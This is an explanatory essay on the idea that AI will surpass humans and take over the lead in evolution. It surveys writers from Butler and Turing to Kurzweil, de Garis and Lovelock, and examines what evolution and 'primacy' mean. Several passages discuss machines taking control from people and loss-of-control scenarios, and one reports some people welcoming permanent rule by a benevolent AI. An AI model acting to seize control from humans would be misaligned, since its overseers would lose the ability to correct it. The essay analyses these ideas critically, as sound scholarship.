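# AI Surpassing Human Intelligence as a Turning Point in Evolution

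## What does it mean to say that AI will surpass us and lead evolution?

Many scientists, philosophers and novelists have held that artificial intelligence (AI) will one day exceed human intelligence, and that a successor will then replace humans in the leading role in evolution on Earth. The novelist Samuel Butler proposed the idea in a letter to a newspaper in 1863, before the computer was invented. Its supporters mean different things by it, including a forecast about technology, a claim about biology, or a view about who ought to inherit the planet.

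In its simplest form, the claim is that humans hold their dominant position on Earth because of their intelligence, and that this position will pass to machines because they will be more intelligent than humans. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) points out that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, and credits human dominance to cleverer brains. Bostrom argues that if machine brains surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

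The claim that AI will surpass us and lead evolution involves several steps, and each needs its own support. The first is that humans owe their position to intelligence. Anyone defending this claim about the past would need to show that the cause was brains rather than hands, large numbers, or knowledge stored up over generations, since one clever person with no teachers or tools does not dominate much. The second is that machines will have more intelligence than humans, a forecast about engineering that is only as clear as the word "intelligence". The third is that more intelligence leads to the top position. This needs a separate argument because humans could keep their place even if the first two claims are true, as keeping a position can depend on different things than gaining it. Humans already own the power stations and write the laws, and Bostrom notes that they also get to make the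 first move, an advantage gorillas did not have with humans.

Even if machines did end up running the planet, it would take a further argument, which often goes unstated, to show that this was an event in evolution and not just a change in who was in control.

### Crossover, AGI, superintelligence and successor

The *crossover* is the point or period when AI surpasses human intelligence across most tasks that matter. It may be a period because AI can gain abilities unevenly. For example, a program that beats every human at the board game Go may be unable to do anything else.

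*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions differ over which humans set the standard. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set it at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things because current models already are, though they still lack generality.

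*Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and the machine should also do the work perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and would keep raising the human standard. Without this limit, the group could in principle build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. The comparison uses a large group rather than one genius because a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

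"Smarter than humans" can therefore mean very different things. A machine could match the median person and still fall far short of what a whole research field can do. In theory, a single scale could measure both levels of ability. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a loose guide, is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, weighted toward simpler ones. On that scale, AGI and superintelligence are regions of a continuum with no natural boundary between them. Actual systems may still be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others.

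A *successor* is whatever takes over the position that humans now hold. It could be a separate lineage of machines, which is what the physicist Max Tegmark has in mind in an interview described in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026). Tegmark would count superintelligent AI as a new species because he takes a species to be something that can preserve its own complexity and copy itself.

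The successor could also be transformed humans, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, insists that this differs from *AI successionism*, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that handing over to it would be good or acceptable. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject that view but still want posthumans to replace the biological species, so long as the posthumans are extensions of themselves. Humans and AI could also unite as parts of one larger thing.

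### What natural selection requires

In everyday speech anything that changes bit by bit "evolves", including cars and tax codes. Biologists mean something narrower: change in the heritable traits of a population over generations. Natural selection is the best-known cause of such change. The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's account of it to three conditions:

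1. *Variation.* Individuals in a population differ in their bodies, their workings or their behaviour.
2. *Differences in reproduction.* The variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. *Heredity.* Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

The finches of Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos, show the conditions at work. The medium ground finch is common there and normally eats small, soft seeds, according to *Every inch a finch*, and its beak varies from bird to bird. A long drought in 1976 and 1977 favoured plants with large, tough-shelled seeds. Only birds with large, powerful beaks could eat these seeds, so more of those birds survived. Beak size runs in families, so the next generation had deeper beaks. *Fluctuating selection*, a survey of such cases, puts the rate of change between 1976 and 1978 at 26.1 kilodarwins, or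 about 5 percent in two years. Heavy rain in 1983 brought the small, soft seeds back, and within a few years beaks had roughly returned to their old size.

None of the three conditions requires life, and a computer can meet them. Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves. Each program's genome is a sequence of instructions, with 26 possible instructions at each position. Daughter programs inherit the genome, and copying errors introduce variation. The programs compete for the memory space and processor time they need for copying. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) explains that nobody has to pick winners, because programs that copy themselves faster have a better chance of leaving offspring. The programs really do multiply and vary, so *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) classes Avida as an instance of Darwinian evolution,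 not a simulation of it.

The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, includes the simplest mathematical model of the process. Take a large population of two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly. Type A makes up a fraction *p* of the population, and *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> are the average numbers of offspring that each type leaves. After one generation the fraction of A is

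*p′* = *pW*<sub>A</sub> / (*pW*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*)*W*<sub>B</sub>)

If A starts at 10 percent and leaves twice as many offspring as B, it reaches 18 percent after one generation and 64 percent after four.

The three conditions do not guarantee change in real populations. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring tend to be slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel, leaving average height unchanged. The process also involves no foresight. A trait spreads because it gives a local, short-term advantage in reproduction, whether or not anyone would call it an improvement.

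The conditions also do not require genes or scarcity. Lewontin says that a population would evolve just the same if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

*Cultural evolution* is change in what the members of a population learn from one another. Large ground finches, for example, founded a breeding population on Daphne Major in 1982, and *DNA Dispose, but Subjects Decide. Learning and the Extended Synthesis* reports that two of the founders' song patterns persisted there until a new song became dominant. Humans hand down languages, tools, recipes and laws. Culture can change much faster than genes, because people learn from others besides their parents and can pass on something they learned last week.

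### Four senses of primacy

Bostrom writes of a "dominant position", and Tegmark, in an interview that InternetUA reported, asks whether humans would remain masters of the Earth. Phrases like these conflate at least four ideas: humans are the most capable beings on the planet, they are in control, they are the main source of change, and most people think they matter most morally. *Primacy* can mean any of these, and humans could lose one and keep another.

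People can control a decision without being the most capable person involved. A patient, for example, decides whether to have an operation, although the surgeon knows more about medicine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. By this definition, people could stay in control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

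People could also lose control while they were still the most capable. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can make people lose some of their control by causing disruption, even if no AI gains control. They also treat control as a matter of degree that exists at different levels. Someone can lose a minor goal but keep the larger one it served, and one group may control a situation in which another has lost control. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warns that key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. This warning is about control and doesn't depend on how the machines would score on an intelligence test.

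Being the main source of change is different from being in control of it. Humans are changing the climate, for example, though nobody set that as a goal. Machines might also come up with nearly all new inventions while people continue to decide which ones to use.

Moral weight depends even less on the other three. A newborn baby can do very little and controls nothing, yet most people think it matters as much as any adult. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Humans in that future would have lost control for good, but their welfare would still count. One can also imagine a future in which machines' interests mattered more than human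 interests, but humans could still switch the machines off.

Arguments about succession often move from one of these senses to another. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes and rejects the view that once AI is better, smarter and more capable, humans would be parochial and selfish to stand in its way. That view moves from a claim about capability to a conclusion about who ought to lead, which requires a moral premise as well.

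### Three kinds of break

People who call the crossover a turning point in evolution may have any of three changes in mind.

One meaning is a break in pace, with evolution, or the technical progress that some writers treat as its continuation, going much faster than before. The best-known version is the *intelligence explosion*, a runaway rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. Genewein and colleagues distinguish two patterns of growth that people often confuse. In exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises as the quantity grows, and only this pattern leads to a *singularity* in the mathematical sense, which is infinite growth in finite time. In finite natural systems, limits typically slow growth long before that. A break in pace need not bring any other break, since humans might still choose every system that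 gets built.

Another is a change in what evolves and how it inherits traits. Most evolutionary change consists of small adaptations, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that some changes alter the units of evolution themselves. When single cells joined into animals, selection could begin to act on whole animals. Biologists call a unit an *evolutionary individual* if it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that selection can act on it as a whole. A *major transition* is a change that creates new units of selection or new ways of storing and passing on information.

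AI might bring new ways of passing on information even if the units stayed the same. A child inherits its parents' genes but not their memories, and has to learn what they know through speech and example. An engineer can copy a program with its memory, so the copy starts with everything the original had learned. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this would eventually make cultural evolution much faster among superintelligent machines than among humans. The new form of inheritance would then cause the faster pace, but these would still be separate changes, and evidence for one would not establish the other.

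The third and last kind of break would be a change in who controls the outcome. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. In its *breeder* scenarios, humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, as they do with wheat. In its *ecosystem* scenarios, selection arises from the open environment, as it does for city rats, even though humans built the city. A move from breeder to ecosystem would be a break of this kind, and it could happen gradually, without sudden acceleration or a new form of inheritance.

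It could also begin with the breeders' own choices. Farmers kept control of their animals because the traits they selected didn't affect the farmers' ability to manage reproduction, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which was involved in the research. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in. AI developers are likely to select for cognitive capacity, which may weaken their control.

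## How have writers since 1863 described the turning point?

Samuel Butler, a sheep breeder in New Zealand, opened the debate with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius". The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed it on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. Butler asked what would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that it would be the machine. Later writers mostly agreed, but they disagreed about how the change would come, whether it would take thousands of years or a few decades, and whether it should be regretted.

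### Machines that rule by serving

Butler's letter traces machines from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. Machines had changed far faster than animals and plants, and he proposes treating them as a new kingdom of nature. Butler says that humans select machines for their usefulness, much as natural selection acts on living things, which makes his account an early breeder scenario. His example is the pocket watch, a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He suggests that if everybody came to use watches, clocks would go extinct like the prehistoric reptiles.

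In his letter to The Press, Butler gives no date for the turning point. Every day people add a little to the machines' power and to their ability to regulate themselves, and he expects self-regulation to do for machines what intellect did for humans. Over the ages, he expects humans to become the inferior race, with the same relation to machines that horses and dogs now have to people. He thinks humans would probably live better than before. The machines would treat them kindly because they would depend on humans for food, repairs and help with reproduction.

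That comfort is conditional, since Butler says machines need people in this way only until they have reproductive organs of their own. He thinks people would like nothing better than to see two steam engines produce young. The comparison with farm animals isn't very reassuring either, since he claims that our eating meat has made animals happier on the whole. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If people reply that this is impossible, he says, they prove that their servitude has already begun.

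Butler developed the letter into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about an imaginary country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. In a later preface, he recalled that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Three chapters present the treatise that persuaded the country to act. Its fictional author fears how quickly machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, points to what machines have become in the last thousand, and asks what they might become in another twenty million. To readers who doubt that a machine could ever have a mind, he replies that anyone who saw the young Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have doubted that conscious life could ever develop there.

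The most original part of the argument explains how machines could come to rule people without wanting anything. In *The Machines*, the next chapter, they "serve that they may rule". Machines cannot compete with one another as animals do, so people compete on their behalf. Anyone who uses inferior machines or fails to invent better ones falls behind. A factory owner who dislikes steam looms, for example, might still have to buy them because a competitor has them. Each purchase pays for the next improvement. People also come to depend on machines so heavily that, according to the treatise, humans would die out within six weeks if they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more.

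*The Machines* argues that machines could have a reproductive system even though people make them, because people could be part of that system. Butler's example is red clover, which he says can reproduce only with the help of the bumblebee. Nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system; the bee is part of that system. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection support Butler on this point, since they do not specify who does the copying.

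Butler admits, however, that no steam engine makes another steam engine. Different workshops make the different parts, and he compares a complicated machine to a city. Selection could then favour a better piston without favouring any particular engine, so it is unclear what is evolving.

Nobody in this story would notice the turning point. The treatise's author imagines readers who find the prospect acceptable. They expect it to take ten thousand years or more and point out that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. He wants nothing to do with them. The thought that anything could surpass his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his distant ancestors were not human. Butler seems to be mocking his own alarmist character, since readers of Darwin knew by then that their ancestors were not human.

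*Erewhon* also contains a reply to the treatise, by a writer who describes machines as extra limbs. In the reply, a spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, humans are evolving through their inventions rather than being replaced by them. The Erewhonians preferred the first treatise and destroyed all inventions from the previous 271 years, after which civil wars nearly ruined the country.

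Butler's own opinion is hard to determine. In another piece for The Press in 1865, he argued that machines are extra limbs for people, and he later denied that he had meant the machine chapters of Erewhon as ridicule of Darwin. Machine intelligence plays a small part in his argument, because people could lose control to steam engines through competition and dependence alone.

### Machines that outthink their makers

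Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, put intelligence at the centre of the turning point in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture he gave to the '51 Society in Manchester around 1951. He proposes educating a machine by letting it learn from experience, then considers what would happen if this worked. Intellectuals would fear for their jobs. Turing thinks they would probably be wrong, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But machine thinking would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, Turing says, we should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*.

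Turing credits Butler with the idea of machines taking control but changes how it happens. In Butler's account, machines gain power over thousands of years because people need them, while Turing has them take control by thinking better than people. He expects this to happen quickly once the method of machine thinking works.

Turing explained why he thought such machines possible in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. A digital computer is universal: with the right program, it can imitate any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour is calculable in principle, a large enough computer could imitate it. Turing acknowledged that quantum physics might make the brain unpredictable even in principle, that the computer would probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the machine then running in Manchester, and that nobody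 knew how to write the program. He still thought it probable that by the end of the century a computer could answer typed questions so well that an examiner would find it extremely difficult to tell its answers from a person's.

Turing was more cautious about what would come next. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he imagines that people keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, and says that as a species we should still feel "greatly humbled". People would remain in control, but they would no longer be the most capable beings on Earth. He compares the danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day surpass us, which troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He says that if machines surpass us at all, they will almost certainly do so within the next thousand years, which he finds close enough to cause anxiety. He refuses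 to offer the usual comfort that some human characteristic will always be beyond a machine.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told television viewers that there was no reason to be depressed. He was speaking in "The Knowledge Explosion", which Fortune (2024) identifies as an episode of the BBC series *Horizon*. NDTV's *Elon Musk Reacts To Old Video Of Writer Arthur Clarke* dates the broadcast to 21 September 1964 and reports that Musk called the clip "prescient". O'Toole (2026) provides a transcript in *Quote Origin* and notes that a slightly different version appeared in *The Listener* magazine that October.

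In the transcript, Clarke predicts that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world will be machines. They will descend from computers that were "complete morons" in 1964 but would start to think within a generation or so. He suspects that biological evolution is nearly over and that a mechanical evolution "thousands of times swifter" is beginning. He says people should count it a privilege to be "stepping stones to higher things", because we superseded the Neanderthals and the Cro-Magnons.

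The comparison with Cro-Magnons and Neanderthals is weak. The Cro-Magnons were early European members of our own species, so we did not supersede them as a different kind of being. Clarke's humans also build their successors and could presumably influence what they are like, whereas the Neanderthals did not design us.

Clarke gave his reasons at greater length in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962). *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces long extracts from the revised edition of 1999. Clarke begins with apes who picked up sticks and stones about a million years ago. Using tools favoured upright walking and skilful hands, and made large canine teeth unnecessary. Clarke therefore says that tools invented humans, because they caused their users to evolve into a successor. The ape-men who first used them died out. He says the cycle is now starting again, but this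 time the tool itself, the computer, is the successor.

In much of the chapter, Clarke argues that flesh is a poor material for building minds. He says electronic parts already worked a million times faster than brain cells. A body has to grow several billionfold as it forms, then spend most of its energy rebuilding itself. No animal is known to sense radio waves or radioactivity. People can live unprotected in only a tiny part of the universe, while machines can withstand extreme heat and cold and journeys that take centuries. Clarke grants that living things have one great advantage in being able to evolve from simple beginnings. He thinks intelligence may therefore need life to get started but can do without it afterwards.

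These are good reasons to send machines to the stars, but much weaker reasons to think machines would replace people on Earth, where bodies like ours do reasonably well.

Clarke expects people to enjoy a brief golden age in partnership with the machines, and thinks some may join their brains to them. He thinks the organic part of such a union would become a hindrance that the machine part had to discard, and sees nothing to regret or fear in that. No individual lives for ever, so he doesn't see why a species should. He dismisses the idea of hostile machines because he believes that greater intelligence brings greater cooperativeness. Much of his optimism depends on this belief, but he gives no evidence for it in the chapter. He became more careful about timing, conceding in a postscript that a computer with the abilities of HAL, the machine in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had proved far harder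 to build than enthusiasts imagined.

### Heirs, and the end of the human era

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, portrayed humanity's successors as its children. *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which machines made by people carry on human culture without them. Moravec takes his model from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. In this theory, some crystals came to use carbon molecules to help them survive and copy themselves, and eventually the molecules could copy themselves without the clay.

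Cairns-Smith called this a genetic takeover, and Moravec believes that a second one is under way. Human genes built brains that can learn and pass on culture. Once machines can maintain and improve themselves, he argues, culture will no longer need human brains or genes. Moravec is more precise than Clarke about what changes. Clarke's mechanical evolution is mainly a faster process with better materials, while Moravec describes the information that matters moving from one system of inheritance to another.

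Moravec also predicted when computers would match the brain's computing power. He estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion calculations per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 to allow for the rest of the brain, which gave ten trillion calculations per second. From the trend in the price of computing, he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. The estimate assumes that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. It also covers only hardware, and a machine with enough power might still lack the right program.

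In Moravec's future, people benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, like elderly parents whose children have left home. He is proud of the machines and thinks little would be lost, since they could remember almost everything about us. People who did not want to fade away could have a robot surgeon transfer their minds to a computer, one layer of brain at a time.

Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, attributes to Moravec's *Mind Children* the harsher statement that "humans clearly face extinction". The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote those words in his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" to summarize Moravec's view. They fairly summarize what happens to biological humans in the book, but leave out the machines' inheritance of human culture, which for Moravec was the point. Readers who share his pride have to accept that a machine can be an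 heir in more than a figurative sense. Parents normally expect their children to care about some of the same things they do, and it is unclear how many of those concerns the machines would inherit along with the culture.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the name "singularity" for the turning point. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, opens by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". Vinge compares the change to the rise of human life on Earth. The thirty years ended in 2023, though he also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

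The superhuman intelligence need not be a separate machine. Besides computers that become superhumanly intelligent on their own, Vinge lists three other routes:

- Large computer networks might "wake up", together with their users.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

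Vinge uses an analogy with natural selection to explain why he expects a sudden change. Animals can adapt and invent, he says, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can test ideas in their heads first. For example, a person can imagine a branch breaking before climbing onto it. Vinge expects greater-than-human intelligence to bring another such jump, partly because it could create still more intelligent beings, as the statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965.

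According to Vinge, no current model of reality is good enough to predict what happens beyond that point. Clarke once expressed a similar reservation in a piece about life in 2001. He thought that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by then, and that once they did "all bets are off".

If nobody can predict what follows the singularity, that is a limit on what forecasters know, and the events themselves may still unfold without a sudden break. A chimpanzee could not have predicted the stock exchange, yet stock exchanges developed gradually from the first markets. The same limit makes it hard to be confident in Vinge's own forecast that the human era ends at the singularity.

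Vinge did not welcome the singularity, and he took the physical extinction of humanity seriously as a possible outcome. He doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because people compete and the technology allows it. But he called humans "the initiators" and said they were free to set initial conditions that would make the outcome less bad. He saw some promise in making people themselves more intelligent.

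### Merger instead of replacement

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a whole history of the universe around this more hopeful route. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides the past and future into six epochs, according to where information resides:

1. *Physics and chemistry.* Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. *Biology.* DNA stores the instructions for building organisms.
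3. *Brains.* Animals store information in patterns of nerve cells.
4. *Technology.* People store it in the designs of hardware and software.
5. *The merger of human technology with human intelligence.* Technology takes in the methods of biology, including those of the human brain.
6. *The universe wakes up.* Intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to serve its own purposes.

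Each epoch uses what the one before it produced. DNA built animals with brains, for example, and some of those animals had hands and made tools. Each epoch takes less time than the last. The turning point is the start of the fifth epoch, and Kurzweil puts the singularity itself in 2045.

He gets the date from a calculation about computing power. Kurzweil allows 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for one human brain, so ten billion brains perform 10<sup>26</sup>. On his projections a thousand dollars will buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends 10<sup>12</sup> dollars a year on computing, the capacity it adds in one year is

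(10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>3</sup>) × 10<sup>26</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second,

which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. As with Moravec's estimate, this measures computation, and a billion times the computation need not mean a billion times the intelligence. Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough and expects scientists to learn the necessary methods by studying the brain.

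In Kurzweil's account, growth stays exponential and finite, with no mathematical break in 2045 or at the end of any earlier epoch. He chose the word "singularity" because change would be so fast by then that it would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced themselves. He expects many people to have enhanced themselves by that point.

In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024), Kurzweil still expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. He expects that in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream will begin to connect the outer layer of the brain to artificial neurons in remote computers, which would multiply people's intelligence millions of times by 2045. He is delighted by this change, though he also discusses serious dangers, including engineered viruses and uncontrolled AI.

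Clarke's question about whether such a union could last applies here. If artificial additions make a mind a million times more powerful, the original brain contributes about a millionth of the whole, and losing it would make almost no difference to the mind's power. Kurzweil would not count this as replacement, because he takes a person to be a pattern that can survive a change of material, much as a river keeps its shape while the water flows through it. Someone who thinks that a person is a living animal would describe the same events as a slow death. Kurzweil and Clarke both expect the biological part to matter less and less, and they differ mainly on whether what remains is still us.

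### War and coexistence

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, thinks people will fight over the turning point before it arrives. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he calls the future machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and thinks they could have a trillion trillion times the capacity of a human brain. He expects humanity to split into two camps over whether to build them. The Cosmists want to build artilects and regard this as the next step in evolution. The Terrans believe artilects might exterminate humanity and are determined to stop anyone from building them. De Garis also describes Cyborgists, who hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. This would not calm the Terrans, who would see a heavily modified person as another artilect.

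In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans have to strike first because resistance might be hopeless once artilects exist, or even once the Cosmists are close to building them. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis expects the war late in the twenty-first century. He extends the rising death tolls of major wars, allows for better weapons, and arrives at billions of dead, which he calls "gigadeath".

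The trend is weak evidence because it relies on a handful of very large wars, and no war since 1945 has come close to the death toll of the Second World War. The forecast also requires a great many people to care more about artilects than about their own survival. His account of the motive for a first strike is more convincing. It explains how two groups that would both prefer peace could still fight if each believed the other would soon be too strong.

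De Garis sides with the Cosmists, though with mixed feelings, and has spent years warning the public about what they may bring. Butler's Cellarius wanted war to the death against the machines, whereas de Garis forecasts a war between people that may kill most of them before any artilect acts.

In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock expected the turning point to be peaceful. Lovelock was the scientist behind the Gaia theory, which holds that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions on Earth. The Novacene is his name for the age that follows the Anthropocene, the period of human dominance, which he says began with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712. The leading inhabitants of the Novacene are electronic beings that design and build themselves. Lovelock calls them cyborgs, although they have no living parts. They might think 10,000 times faster than people and would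 see us roughly as we see plants. He thought the new age might already have begun, and pointed to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself.

Lovelock expects the cyborgs to coexist with organic life because of the climate. The Sun slowly gives off more heat as it ages, and according to Gaia theory, living things have kept the Earth cool enough, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Lovelock thinks that neither cyborgs nor organic life could cope if the Earth became much hotter than about 50°C, so the cyborgs would have good reason to keep this cooling system working.

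Lovelock, like Butler, relied on machines and organic life needing each other, and his argument has a similar gap. Butler's machines need people as mechanics, but Lovelock's cyborgs need forests and plankton to keep the planet cool. Forests and plankton could do this without people, who have lately been warming the planet. The cyborgs therefore have more reason to protect organic life in general than to protect humans. Beings that think 10,000 times faster than we do might also find another way to stay cool, such as shading the Earth from space. Lovelock expected organic life to give way eventually, and he was content with that because he saw humans as the parents and midwives of beings who would go on understanding the universe.

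### How the accounts compare

| Author | Rupture or continuity | Replacement or merger | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863, 1872) | Continuity: small improvements over thousands of years | Replacement as rulers; humans live on like domestic animals | Alarm, with a good deal of satire |
| Turing (1951) | Rupture in pace once machines can learn; probably within a thousand years if at all | Machines take control | Wry and somewhat anxious |
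| Clarke (1962, 1964) | Evolution continues, but thousands of times faster | Short partnership, then replacement | Glad |
| Moravec (1988) | Rupture in inheritance, over several decades | Replacement by heirs; individuals may transfer their minds | Proud |
| Vinge (1993) | Rupture, beyond which prediction fails | Either, depending on the route | Fearful, with some hope |
| Kurzweil (2005, 2024) | Continuity: steady exponential growth that looks like a rupture | Merger | Glad |
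| De Garis (2005) | Rupture through war between humans | Replacement if the Cosmists win | Torn |
| Lovelock (2019) | A new age in the continuing history of Gaia | Coexistence under the machines' lead, perhaps replacement later | Glad |

Over time, writers came to expect the turning point sooner. The calm readers in *Erewhon* expect it to take ten thousand years or more, and Turing allowed a thousand, while Moravec and Vinge thought in decades. The shift reflects progress in computing, but several writers' predictions were too early. For example, Clarke's ultra-intelligent machines did not arrive by 2001.

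All eight treat the development of machines as a further stage in the history of life. They do so mostly by analogy with the rise of humans or with the first genes. Only Butler asks in any detail how machines vary, compete and reproduce.

They also expect development to continue unless somebody stops it by force. The Erewhonians smash their machines and de Garis's Terrans go to war, but none of the eight expects people to agree peacefully on a lasting halt. Vinge argues that any country or company that held back would give its rivals the advantage. The others mostly assume that development will continue, without giving a reason.

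Finally, these writers assume that nature has a top position, that humans hold it now, and that the only questions are who will hold it next and whether that successor will in some sense be human. Butler came closest to doubting this when he remarked in *The Machines* that ants and bees still organise their communities better than people do, that horses are still stronger, and that dogs are better at self-sacrifice.

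## Can any species lead evolution?

The idea that machines will take over the lead in evolution assumes that evolution can have a leader. A runner can lead a race because all the runners are heading for the same finish, and a species could lead evolution in that sense only if life were advancing in some direction. *Evolutionary Progress from Darwin to Dawkins* (1999) describes biologists as deeply divided on this for more than a century and a half. According to the London Review of Books' *Nonzero*, the idea of progress has largely fallen from favour among them. It hasn't helped that, after Darwin, some writers used the phrase "more highly evolved" to rank human races and claim that the higher ones had a right to rule, as The Independent's *Better than bacteria* recalls.

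### Huxley's single line of progress

The British biologist Julian Huxley, who helped to join Darwin's theory to genetics, argued that evolution has a leading line. His argument in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (Huxley, 1942) starts from the fossil record. One group after another became dominant, meaning that it was complex for its time and branched into many forms while its rivals dwindled. Trilobites gave way to sea scorpions, which gave way to armoured fish without jaws. True fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals followed.

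Huxley finds that the dominant groups had two kinds of advantage over others: more control over the environment and more independence from changes in it. Fish with muscular tails swam better than trilobites. The shelled egg freed reptiles from breeding in water, and warm blood let birds and mammals stay active in the cold. He therefore defines progress as a rise in the highest level of control and independence that life has reached.

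He looks only at the highest level, so it doesn't matter to him that the lamp shell *Lingula* has hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, or that tapeworms have lost organs their ancestors had. He says cars were an advance even though pack animals are still more convenient in some places. He also separates progress from specialisation, which improves one way of life while limiting others. Birds gained flight, for example, but their forelimbs, which might have become hands, became wings.

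Huxley then searches the animal kingdom for lines that could still advance. Insects breathe through fine tubes, which keeps them small. Molluscs never had much success outside the water. Most mammals specialised early, developing hooves, claws or a keen sense of smell. That leaves humans, and Huxley thinks it highly improbable that any other animal would develop conceptual thought if they were wiped out. He writes that progress now "hangs on but a single thread", the human germ line. In February 1942 he told a Harvard audience that man was "the trustee of evolutionary progress", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Man Alone Able to Progress*. He said that natural selection had been slow because it was blind, and that conscious design could do better, as it did with machines.

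Huxley later turned this idea into something close to a creed. In February 1951, he sketched a "new religion for the future" and named it transhumanism (Dunér, 2025, *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*). In the essay *Transhumanism* (Huxley, 1957), he writes that it is as if man had suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". Huxley adds that man wasn't asked whether he wanted the job and can't refuse it, because his actions set the future direction of evolution on Earth whether or not he is conscious of it.

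Huxley's metaphor makes it easy to confuse the causal claim that human actions now shape the future of life with the claim that humans hold a kind of office, with duties attached. The second claim doesn't follow from the first.

Huxley's definition of progress is also less neutral than he believed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had complained that talk of progress was mostly man's tendency to pat himself on the back. Huxley replied that even a philosophical tapeworm would have to admit it was a degenerate blind alley. That reply may not work for bacteria. Huxley doesn't count numbers as progress, partly because bacteria and houseflies would then outrank people, and he doesn't count survival either. His brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, accepted the test of control and independence but observed in *Reflections on Progress* (1947) that single-celled organisms may very likely outlive their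 "more progressive rivals".

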